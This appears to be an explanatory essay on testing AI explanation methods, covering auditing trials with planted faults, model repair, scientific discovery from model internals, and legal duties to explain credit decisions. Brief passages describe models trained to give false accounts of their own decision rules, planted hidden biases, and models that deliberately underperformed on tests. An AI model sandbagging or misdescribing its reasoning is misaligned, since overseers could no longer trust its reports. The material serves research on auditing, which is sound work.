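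### Does looking inside beat asking?

If questioning a model is enough to reveal its fault, a tool that seems to reveal the fault may have added nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by choosing in advance what explanation, if any, each model would learn to give. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, others learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

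An investigator saw ten cases with the model's decisions, and sometimes the model's own explanation or the output of one tool. It then had to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool could help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the information (in natural units) that the tool adds about the decision, beyond the cases and explanation that the investigator already has. If I is 0.02, the gain can be at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained itself fully and truthfully, I is 0 and no tool can help. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that investigators predicted correctly.

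| Added to the ten cases | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a voting program replaces the investigator | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

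When the model was truthful, asking it worked best. Otherwise the best tool was RelP, which, like the gradient, scores how much each fact affected the decision. It added about 4 or 5 points. Circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another, and the other two tools that read internal representations gave no reliable improvement. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what the scores depended on. More than half of the variation in RelP's scores came from whether the model's rule used a fact. For the logit lens that share was about 2%, and nearly half of the variation came from which fact was being scored. The logit lens detected the car's colour in the model's internal representations whether or not colour affected the decision.

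The voting program in the last row used no explanations and did not look inside the model. It tried many possible rules, kept those that fitted the ten cases, and let them vote. When the model's explanations were false, the program's result was almost identical to RelP's. The program had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took, which a real auditor would not. Still, its result shows that an investigator can learn a lot from ten decisions just by reasoning about them more systematically.

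With only three cases, an investigator using RelP led one with no tool by about 10 points in the two conditions without truthful explanations. The lead shrank as the investigators saw more cases. A tool for examining the model's internals is therefore most useful when the investigator can ask only a few questions or each question takes a lot of time or money.

Questioning has also missed some faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. Still, investigators in these trials generally did at least as well by questioning a model cleverly as by looking inside it, unless the model misdescribed itself or said nothing. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise consider it unclear whether current methods of looking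 inside a model can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### The way the fault got in

All these trials assume that a planted fault resembles one that arises by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault can damage the rest of the model, and that this damage may change which tools seem to work.

Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando*. These models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning on school mathematics problems was easy to tell from the original model's. Planting the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most, so its poor results in *Pando* may be partly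 due to the damage to the test models.

In a trial closer to real use, they planted biases in a model that answers medical questions. One version favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favoured low doses for Asian patients. A language model then audited 163 such models within a fixed number of turns. Each use of a tool for inspecting a model's internals counted as two turns, which is a fairer way to account for it than the one *AuditBench* used.

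All three tools helped uncover the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (the correlation was 0.79). Damage to a model was not consistently related to how much the tools revealed. They revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. Wang and colleagues point out that these are only correlations.

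They recommend diluting the fault after planting it, by averaging the faulty model's weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × faulty weights.

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and brought the model's other abilities closer to the original's. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to count as planted. An auditor who is good at finding heavy-handed faults in damaged models may do worse when the fault is diluted, so it would make sense to test tools on both kinds of model.

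### Where an explanation can change a model

Someone who has found a fault may want to use the explanation to repair it. They can intervene at any of the five places Weber and colleagues listed.

The simplest way to use an explanation to improve a model is to change the training data. If a saliency map shows that a network relies on a hospital tag in the images, developers can crop the tag out, or add it to images of every class, and retrain the network.

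The second option is to change features inside the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a system called Sieve, whose developers strengthened a language model's internal features for regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The model then did better on programming problems that required regular expressions. The same paper describes a network by Koh and colleagues that grades arthritis from knee X-rays by first scoring medical concepts. When experts corrected the concept scores, the grades became more accurate. This method requires experts to draw up a list of concepts for the task, and such lists do not transfer easily to other tasks.

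Such repairs can fail when the input changes. Kissane and colleagues searched conversations and found a feature that seemed to control whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it did not work the same way on ordinary web text.

Researchers can also add a penalty to the loss. In simplified form,

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ_{i in S} (∂f/∂x_i)²,

where S is the set of pixels that the network should ignore and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then pushes the network towards outputs that do not change when those pixels change slightly. But a tag is either there or not. If the network's output jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between no tag and a full tag, and is flat everywhere else, the gradient is zero for every real image. The penalty is then zero too, even though the tag decides the output. A team that used this method would still need to paste in the tag to check that the repair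 had worked.

Changing the gradients means adjusting the network's training updates, for instance by making them larger for features the explanation rates as relevant. Changing the model can mean removing parts the explanation rates as irrelevant, which makes the network smaller but not necessarily more accurate.

### The volcano detector

Beker's work on volcanoes is an example of changing the training data. It uses satellite radar, which measures ground movement to within millimetres a year. Few volcanoes swell or sink at any time, so real examples are scarce. In *Explainability Analysis of CNN in Detection of Volcanic Deformation Signal*, Beker, Ansari and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a network on simulated maps of ground movement. They examined it with Grad-CAM and with t-SNE, which plots inputs close together when the network represents them similarly.

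The simulated maps had left out the patterns that caused false alarms on slopes, because those patterns are hard to simulate. In *Detection of Volcanic Deformations in InSAR Velocity Maps*, Beker, Ansari and colleagues (2022) trained the network further on a new set that combined real data from slopes with simulated volcanoes. The retrained network detected all ten deforming volcanoes in the region, which were moving by 0.4 to 1.8 centimetres a year.

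Beker's *Deep Learning for Subtle Volcanic Deformation Detection With InSAR Data* reports that the final version of the model detected even the slowest deformation, 5 millimetres a year at Lazufre. It also reports the first confirmed deformation of another volcano, Cerro El Condor. The t-SNE plot also showed what the new training set still lacked. Some of the remaining problems came from atmospheric noise that varies with altitude.

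This is a real improvement in a useful system, but it is less clear what the explanations contributed. Besides retraining the network, Beker and colleagues filtered the real test maps to remove false alarms and adjusted the period the measurements covered. Any of these changes could have helped, and the team could have traced the false alarms to slopes without Grad-CAM.

### The same effort without explanations

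To find out what the explanations added, two teams would have to start with the same faulty network, the same list of its mistakes and the same number of working hours. Only one team would receive the Grad-CAM maps. Both teams could then collect new data and retrain the network.

Suppose the original network raises 40 false alarms, the team with maps reduces this to 10, and the team without them reduces it to 12. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 30 fewer false alarms to the maps, although the team without maps eliminated 28 and the maps account for only 2 more. Retraining a third network on the same amount of randomly chosen real data would show how much of the improvement came from using any real data. The researchers would need several teams with maps and several without, because one skilled analyst could easily make more difference than the maps.

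The audits of 2026 already use this design for finding faults. In *Pando*, every investigator sees the same ten cases, with or without a tool, and in *AuditBench*, every investigator can chat with the model for the same number of tokens. Retraining trials could use the design too. The models in *Pando* would suit them because the researchers know the rule each model follows and could measure exactly how much of it a repair had removed.

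Researchers can sometimes find and reduce a model's faults without explaining individual outputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* recounts one such case, involving models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models could often give the right answer after reading only one of the two sentences, because of quirks in how people had written the examples. Researchers discovered this shortcut by experiment. They then reduced the problem in several ways, such as choosing harder examples, filtering out easy ones, and training the model against a second network that tried to exploit the shortcut.

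However, Srikanth and Rudinger later found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on the one-sentence shortcut, even though it was available to them. A faithful explanation could have saved some effort by showing which models needed the repair.

### Predicting failures in advance

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets a higher standard for explanations than finding or repairing a known fault. It argues that an explanation is good enough to evaluate a model only if it predicts the model's behavior in untested conditions, could be disproved by a test, and holds up when the analysis is repeated on other data.

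Its main example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the translation masculine. It could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person being a man, which would not. Both descriptions fit all the training data, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence in which the doctor is a woman. A researcher who commits to one description can therefore test it on such a sentence before any user complains.

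In the paper's assessment, none of four common families of methods meets all three requirements. Probes get a clear pass on repeatability and a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on repeatability, concept-based networks like the one for arthritis fail on prediction, and attention weights fail on all three.

The trials support this modest assessment. *Pando* effectively tests prediction, and the best tool added about 5 points. When the hidden rule used four facts, investigators predicted between 57% and 61% of decisions correctly, whichever tool they had. The rules gave the more common answer up to 60% of the time, so always guessing that answer would have done nearly as well. The new cases were also of the same kind as the ten the investigators had seen, and predicting a failure in an unfamiliar situation should be harder.

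The X-ray maps were less accurate as predictions. A map that marks the hospital tag implies that adding the tag will change the output. This was false for the networks without the fault, and a researcher could have found that out within minutes by pasting the tag into an X-ray.

A team that only wants leads to follow up does not have to meet this demanding standard. The investigator that found the bias against AI regulation did not need the autoencoder to predict anything, because it could test each lead by asking the model another question. The standard matters more when nobody can run such a test, or when the first failure would be serious.

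Beker's team made the maps after the failures, but could still have used them to predict where the network would raise false alarms on another mountain range. Before running the network there, the team could have marked the slopes and salt lakes where the maps led them to expect false alarms, and asked a colleague who had seen only the earlier list of mistakes to mark where they expected them.

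## Confirmation outside the model: explanations meant for discovery

Marking the slopes before running the network would test what the Grad-CAM maps implied about the network. A volcanologist who wants to learn about volcanoes from the same maps also needs a test that could show that the network is wrong about the ground. A claim of discovery requires both an accurate explanation of the model and a model that is accurate about the world.

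A faithful explanation can still fail at the second step. Suppose a network learns to tell protected wilderness from farmland in satellite images, and a faithful explanation map highlights the bogs. Bogs may be part of what makes land wild, or governments may have protected them because nobody could farm them. The map would look the same in both cases. *From scientific theory to duality of predictive artificial intelligence models* notes that studies often do not distinguish clearly between model explanation, interpretation and causality.

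Researchers can sometimes test the first step without looking inside the model. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) describes two experiments with networks that separate interesting particle collisions from background. Baldi and colleagues gave a network extra quantities that physicists calculate from physical laws, and its performance hardly improved. Chang and colleagues removed the information about such quantities from the data, and performance collapsed. The networks had apparently learned these quantities on their own. The experiments did not reveal how, but a scientist who wants to know which information matters may not need that explanation.

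### Equally accurate models that disagree

Correlated features cause trouble at both steps. Suppose that in a region's fire records, dry soil and dry vegetation always go together. Let s and v be the dryness of the soil and of the vegetation, measured from their averages, and suppose that the true fire risk is 3v, so only the vegetation matters. Every model of the form

f = a·s + b·v, with a + b = 3,

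fits the records perfectly, because s and v are always equal there. The table gives the interventional Shapley values from four such models for a day when both are 2 units above average. The last column gives each model's prediction for a place where the soil is just as dry but the vegetation is average.

| Model | Score for soil | Score for vegetation | Predicted risk if only the soil is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
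| 3v | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3s | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5s + 1.5v | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6s − 3v | 12 | −6 | 12 |

Each pair of scores describes its model accurately. But a scientist who trained the second model would conclude that only the soil matters, and one who trained the fourth would conclude that dry vegetation prevents fires. Observations from places where the soil is dry but the vegetation is not would rule out three of the models, whereas more records like the existing ones would not help.

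The observational Shapley value gives soil and vegetation 3 each for all four models, just as it split the credit between income and neighbourhood wealth. That removes the disagreement but still doesn't show which of them drives the fires.

Training several models and comparing their explanations might not reveal the problem, because the explanations could all agree. A common way to keep weights small is to add a² + b² to the loss. For any fixed total of a and b, that penalty is lowest when the two are equal. Ten teams who used this penalty would all wrongly find that soil and vegetation matter equally.

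Some methods add errors of their own. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes, and Höhl and colleagues note that it assumes the features are independent. To plot the effect of soil, the software has to run the model on dry soil under wet vegetation. The records contain no such case, so the model's output could be almost anything. A related method, accumulated local effects, stays closer to combinations found in the data. It describes each model better, but it would still give a different result for each of the four.

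### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Chess is a good case for discovery because anyone can test a plan by playing it out. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people did not have.

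They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had also considered. Let z⁺_t and z⁻_t be the network's internal numbers t moves into the better and the worse line. In simplified form, they looked for a vector v that

minimises Σ_i |v_i|, subject to v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t up to T.

The constraint makes v represent something that the better line has more of at every move. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so that v represents one idea rather than a mixture. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

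Schut and colleagues kept a concept vector only if they could teach its concept to an early version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

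| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. By the usual formula, thirteen whole-number changes with that pattern have a standard error of at least 0.32. If the standard error were near that minimum, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

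In one puzzle, for example, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it straight away. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

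Not every lesson worked. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe a concept that favours space over recovering lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

It is harder to tell what the concepts added to AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters saw positions and solutions, but no name or description of any concept. Any strong chess program could have supplied positions and solutions, so the analysis contributed the choice of positions that belonged together. To measure that contribution, Schut and colleagues would have needed a comparison group of grandmasters who studied equally difficult positions chosen at random. They acknowledge that the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves,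 though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that.

They did run such a comparison with early versions of AlphaZero. The versions trained on a concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the concept-trained versions also improved more on random test positions, so the chosen positions may have been better teaching material in general.

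### Markers of future disease

In medicine, the second step requires new patients, because researchers can't play out a position to see who wins, as they can in a game. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, started from existing networks that turn abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into long lists of numbers. They used sparse autoencoders to break those lists down into 4,285 features, then tested each feature against 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan in 14,652 patients.

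That makes 604,185 pairs, of which about 30,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Holland and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by the number of pairs and required a p-value of at most 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. They found 4,463 associations with a higher risk of disease, involving 397 features.

They then tested the same associations, without retraining anything, on patients they had set aside. Among 3,667 patients from the original site, 69.3% of the associations reappeared. At a second site, with 17,224 patients, 74.3% did. At a third site, in another state, few patients had laboratory results, so they tested only the features from scans and reports, and 54.7% of those associations reappeared. An association that failed to reappear could still be real. The original site's test group was probably too small to detect some real associations, which would explain why a larger share reappeared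 at the second site.

For example, a feature they interpreted as cirrhosis with swollen veins predicted later liver cancer. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the feature multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.45 in the original data, and by 2.55, 1.73 and 1.64 in the other three groups. Doctors already know that cirrhosis can lead to liver cancer, so this result was a check on the method.

Whether the original networks relied on a feature matters less here than usual, because anyone can compute the feature for a new patient and check whether it predicts a disease. The feature's name still matters. If the feature named for cirrhosis responded to something else in the reports, it would still be linked with cancer, but a scientist would draw the wrong conclusion from that link.

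Testing at several hospitals guards against chance and local quirks, such as the metal tokens on the pneumonia X-rays, but it does not rule out a common cause. Some of the features detected tubes and drains, which very ill people have in every hospital, so a drain could predict later illness everywhere without causing it. Holland and colleagues adjusted for other conditions in the records, which weakened associations that reflected general illness, but they could not adjust for anything missing from the records.

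Beyond a plain prediction of risk, the features gave researchers particular things to measure. Nearly half of the high-risk features from scans were not consistently mentioned in the radiologists' reports. Holland and colleagues also compared the features with markers from the medical literature. An AI agent searched 342,647 papers and could reproduce 411 published markers in the hospital data. Among the ten best markers of each kind for each disease, 64.8% of the associations from the features held up in new patients, compared with 41.2% of those from the literature.

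Few studies of explanations include such a comparison. This one favours the features, however, because Holland and colleagues chose the 141 diagnoses that were easiest to predict from the networks' numbers. The literature might do better on diseases chosen another way.

A smaller project examined Pleiades, a network from the company Prima Mente that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, concluded that Pleiades relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire tested this idea with a much simpler model that received only the lengths, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a simple classifier based on this finding also worked on an independent group of patients.

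The simple model's result shows that fragment length carries information about the disease. The result is weaker evidence that Pleiades uses fragment length, since length could be informative even if Pleiades relied on something else. Removing information about length from the data, with the method Chang and colleagues used in particle physics, would test that directly. For a doctor who wants a cheap blood test, though, the simple model's result matters more than how Pleiades works.

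### Why a familiar answer is weak support

Many studies only note that an explanation agrees with what experts already know. For instance, Biass and colleagues found that crops suffer more than forests after an eruption. This is plausible, but SHAP could only describe a model of past damage. Before another eruption, researchers could record the damage the model predicts for each kind of vegetation and each depth of stones, then compare those predictions with satellite images taken afterwards.

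Agreement counts for little because it is so easy to get. Suppose that 10% of the features marked by an explanation method are real signs of a disease. Experts can think of a plausible mechanism for 90% of the real signs, but also for 80% of the false ones. The chance that a feature with a plausible mechanism is real is then

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11,

hardly more than the 10% it started with. Now suppose that the researchers test the feature on new patients, and that 80% of real signs and 5% of false ones pass. After a pass, the chance is

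0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

Boge and Mosig discuss a network that Wagner and colleagues trained on tissue images to recognise tumours with faulty DNA repair, a fault that affects how well immune therapy works. One of the network's heatmaps marked regions rich in mucus, which fits the accepted account of how such tumours develop. But the researchers needed that account to make sense of the heatmap, so the heatmap could not serve as a separate test of it. Only a heatmap that pointed to something outside the account would have given them a new prediction to check.

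Recovering known facts supports the method in general. If the method had missed the link between cirrhosis and liver cancer, nobody should have trusted its other findings. But known signs tend to be strong and so easier to find, which makes recovering them weaker evidence that the method can find faint signs nobody has noticed yet.

### Boge and Mosig's case for explanations in science

Boge and Mosig argue that explanation methods can help scientists understand the world as well as the model, provided the scientists test what they infer. In their view, prediction alone isn't enough. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had been open for half a century, but it doesn't show why proteins fold as they do.

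Their historical example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured it, and the British navy began giving sailors a daily ration in 1797. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes, or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic supply. Similarly, people who use a model that predicts well but has no explanation cannot tell which change of conditions will make it fail.

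Boge and Mosig argue that a saliency map can help explain a disease as well as a network, because it can reveal which patterns in the data made the network successful, and those patterns may have causes in the world. The map alone is not yet an explanation. Earlier critics such as Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman have objected that such outputs are nothing like the claims that make up a scientific explanation. Boge and Mosig accept that a scientist has to combine the map with background knowledge to form a hypothesis. The hypothesis must also predict something that its rivals do not. Otherwise it is a "just so story", the charge that Gould and Lewontin made against biologists who could invent a use for every trait of an animal.

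To say how well a hypothesis H explains a result E, they borrow a measure from Schupbach and Sprenger:

explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)].

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that H has no bearing on E. With the invented figures above, the hypothesis that a feature is a real sign has a power of about 0.36 when E is that experts find it plausible, and about 0.93 when E is that it passes a test in new patients.

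The case they consider most successful comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to tell compounds that act on two targets in the body, which can be useful in a drug, from those that act on only one. They then used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that mattered to the prediction. In some compounds, the marked atoms formed a caffeine molecule within the larger one. A few single-target compounds also contained caffeine, and the models misclassified almost all of them, which is good evidence that the models relied on caffeine.

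For the second step, Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found 2008 work by Pretorius and colleagues on other compounds built around caffeine. Those compounds also acted on two targets, the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left.

Pretorius and colleagues studied caffeine compounds, so their results cannot show how often similar compounds without caffeine act on the same two targets. Chemists also publish fewer failures than successes, so a literature search tends to turn up successes. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest a better test, collecting many varied compounds with and without caffeine and comparing how often each group acts on both targets. Even a clear result might not apply to other pairs of targets, since models trained on one pair in an earlier study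 typically did no better than guessing on another.

A more serious objection is that if a hypothesis becomes credible only by passing an independent test, it doesn't matter where the hypothesis came from. A chemist who got the idea about caffeine from a dream would have learned just as much from the same experiment. The explanation doesn't even have to be faithful, since a false account of the model can suggest a true hypothesis about the world.

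The objection is right about any single hypothesis once someone has tested it. But laboratories can test only a few of their ideas, so a source whose suggestions pass more often is worth having, and hypotheses drawn from false accounts of a model will probably pass less often than those drawn from true ones. Boge and Mosig claim only that explanations facilitate understanding, which is compatible with this. One success with caffeine cannot show whether explanations make hypotheses more likely to pass, because that requires testing many hypotheses. The two-team comparison suggested for retraining could test this, with the marked atoms replacing the Grad-CAM maps and a count of how many of each team's new compounds acted on both targets.

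## Legal standards and consistency tests: explanations meant to justify a decision

A chemist misled by an explanation can find out by testing more compounds, but someone refused a loan by a bank has only one decision, one set of reasons and no access to the model. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, use the term prediction-recipients for people who don't use a system themselves but are directly affected by its output. The group also includes hospital patients and offenders in custody. Lawyers and courts may want the same explanation on their behalf.

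According to McDermid and colleagues, a person who wants to challenge a decision needs an explanation of that specific output, given after the decision is made. Learning that income matters to the model in general doesn't help a borrower much, because income may not be why this application was rejected. The borrower also has to be able to understand the explanation, and someone has to be able to check it.

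McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods don't justify decisions in the ordinary sense of giving good reasons for them. If a lender's model marks people down for their postcode, SHAP may show this correctly, but it can't show that the lender ought to use postcodes. The people who chose the data and trained the model have to justify that. But nobody can challenge them about it without knowing that the model used postcodes, so a justification has to start from a faithful explanation.

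Few of the remote sensing studies aimed to justify anything. In lending, the law often obliges companies to give reasons.

### What the law requires

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

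The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice read this as a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The agency also had to explain how it had reached the actual result, not just the more favourable one. The judges added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

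An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted the customer to get more: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the customer could check the agency's explanation. The Court of Justice did not require any such list. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

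This GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in one respect, because it covers decisions that a company takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, which can include those where an employee makes the final decision. It entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Article 86 applies only where other EU law gives no such right, so AlgoSoc argues that it matters only when the GDPR does not already entitle the person to an explanation.

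Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, kept that date except for provisions with dates of their own. One exception is the set of rules that classify the uses listed in the Act's Annex III as high-risk, which now apply only from 2 December 2027. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, as the trade association Leaseurope explains. So a refused borrower probably can't rely on Article 86 before that date.

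Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, so a bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might avoid the duty. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The American rules apply whether or not the lender uses AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statement of reasons for refusing credit must be specific and give the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they missed the required score is not enough. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires in its official interpretation that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks giving more than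 four reasons is unlikely to help. According to notes to the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender cannot comply by ticking a listed reason it did not use.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) specifically addressed credit decisions made by complex algorithms. The agency withdrew it in May 2025, but Regulation B itself still applies to those decisions.

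| Legal duty | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must it be intelligible? | Does it name a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | By implication | Yes | No |
| US Regulation B | Yes, about which factors counted | Partly, since reasons must be specific | No |

A manual for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) says Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions. A company could easily take "clear and meaningful" to mean plausible, and the customer in Vienna did receive a clear account. The tests therefore have to be based on what the person needs the explanation for.

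### Does changing the reason change the outcome?

Suppose a bank calculates

score = 300 + 5 × income + 10 × years in current job − 4 × debt,

with income and debt in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 500. An applicant earns €30,000, has spent two years in her job and owes €10,000. She scores 430, so the bank refuses.

To test a stated reason, someone changes the fact it cites to a more favourable value, keeps the rest of the application the same, and reruns the model. The table gives the results for several changes, the last two of which alter two facts at once.

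| Change to the application | New score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €44,000 | 500 | Approved |
| Nine years in the job | 500 | Approved |
| No debt | 470 | Refused |
| No debt and an income of €36,000 | 500 | Approved |
| A new job that pays €44,000 | 480 | Refused |

If the bank gives her debt as the only reason, it names a factor that counted, but she could pay off everything she owes and still be refused. If it says she has too many credit cards, which the formula ignores, her score will stay at 430 however many she cancels. The decision is a refusal in both cases, so a tester who recorded only the decision would miss the difference between an incomplete reason and a false one.

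Changing all the stated reasons together tests whether the list is complete. If the bank would still refuse the loan when every stated reason had a favourable value, it must have left a reason out. A list of debt and income passes the test, because an applicant with no debt and an income of €36,000 gets the loan.

The test is less informative close to the threshold. An applicant with a score of 499 would get the loan with €200 more income, €250 less debt or about five more weeks in the job. Any one of these changes would reverse the decision, so the test can't identify the principal reason.

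An explanation can also pass a test and still mislead. The lender in Hinns and colleagues' cherry-picking experiment reported only changes that reversed the model's output, but withheld those that involved sex. An applicant who tried the advice would have found that it worked, and would have had no reason to suspect that her sex mattered.

When an employee makes the final decision, rerunning the model tests only the score. The tester would also have to show the original and altered applications to different loan officers, without telling them which was which, and compare the refusal rates for the two versions. Otherwise the bank could attribute a refusal to the score when the cause was something the officer disliked.

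### Do like cases get like reasons?

The Viennese customer's explanation failed an even simpler check, which is that an explanation should at least support the decision it is meant to explain. A score that shows very good credit standing does not support a refusal over €10 a month. Anyone can make this check without access to the model, but many false explanations would pass it, because a bank can always name something unfavourable in an application.

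A stronger check is to compare applicants with the same relevant data. If they receive different reasons, the lender has to account for the difference. The cause may be the explanation method rather than the model, since different methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. It may also be a choice that the lender never mentions.

Take the woman with 430 points again. The average applicant earns €35,000, has eight years in the job and owes €5,000, which gives a score of 535. The Shapley values for this formula are each weight multiplied by the difference from the average:

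- income: 5 × (30 − 35) = −25;
- years in the job: 10 × (2 − 8) = −60;
- debt: −4 × (10 − 5) = −20.

This makes her short time in the job the main reason. The bank could instead compare her with people who only just got a loan. If they typically earn €40,000, have two years in the job and owe €5,000, then income accounts for −50 points, debt for −20 and her time in the job for none. Both calculations describe the same formula correctly, but if two branches of the bank used different comparisons, they would give identical applicants different reasons. The comparison with people who narrowly succeeded is more useful to her, because she is trying to reach 500 rather than the average.

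The list of scores that the expert in Vienna wanted would allow this kind of check on real cases, but scores alone would show little. A man who earns €40,000, less than the €44,000 she would need, gets 542 points if he has five years in his job and owes €2,000. His approval is consistent with her refusal, but only someone who knows his other details can see this. The customer can't get those details simply by asking, because they are other people's personal data. The Court of Justice requires companies to submit disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which can therefore see these details.

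As with randomly chosen saliency maps, a consistency test would have to cover about 60 cases for a 95% chance of catching a rule that is wrong 5% of the time. One exception shows that the rule is not the one the lender applied, but it doesn't show which applicant the lender treated wrongly.

Consistency does not make a reason acceptable either. A bank that refused everyone from one neighbourhood, and always gave the neighbourhood as the reason, would pass this test and the previous one, though its customers would at least know what to challenge. Since people can design explanations to hide what a model relies on, a court should have someone independent of the lender run the tests on the model that made the decision.

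### What can the applicant do with the reason?

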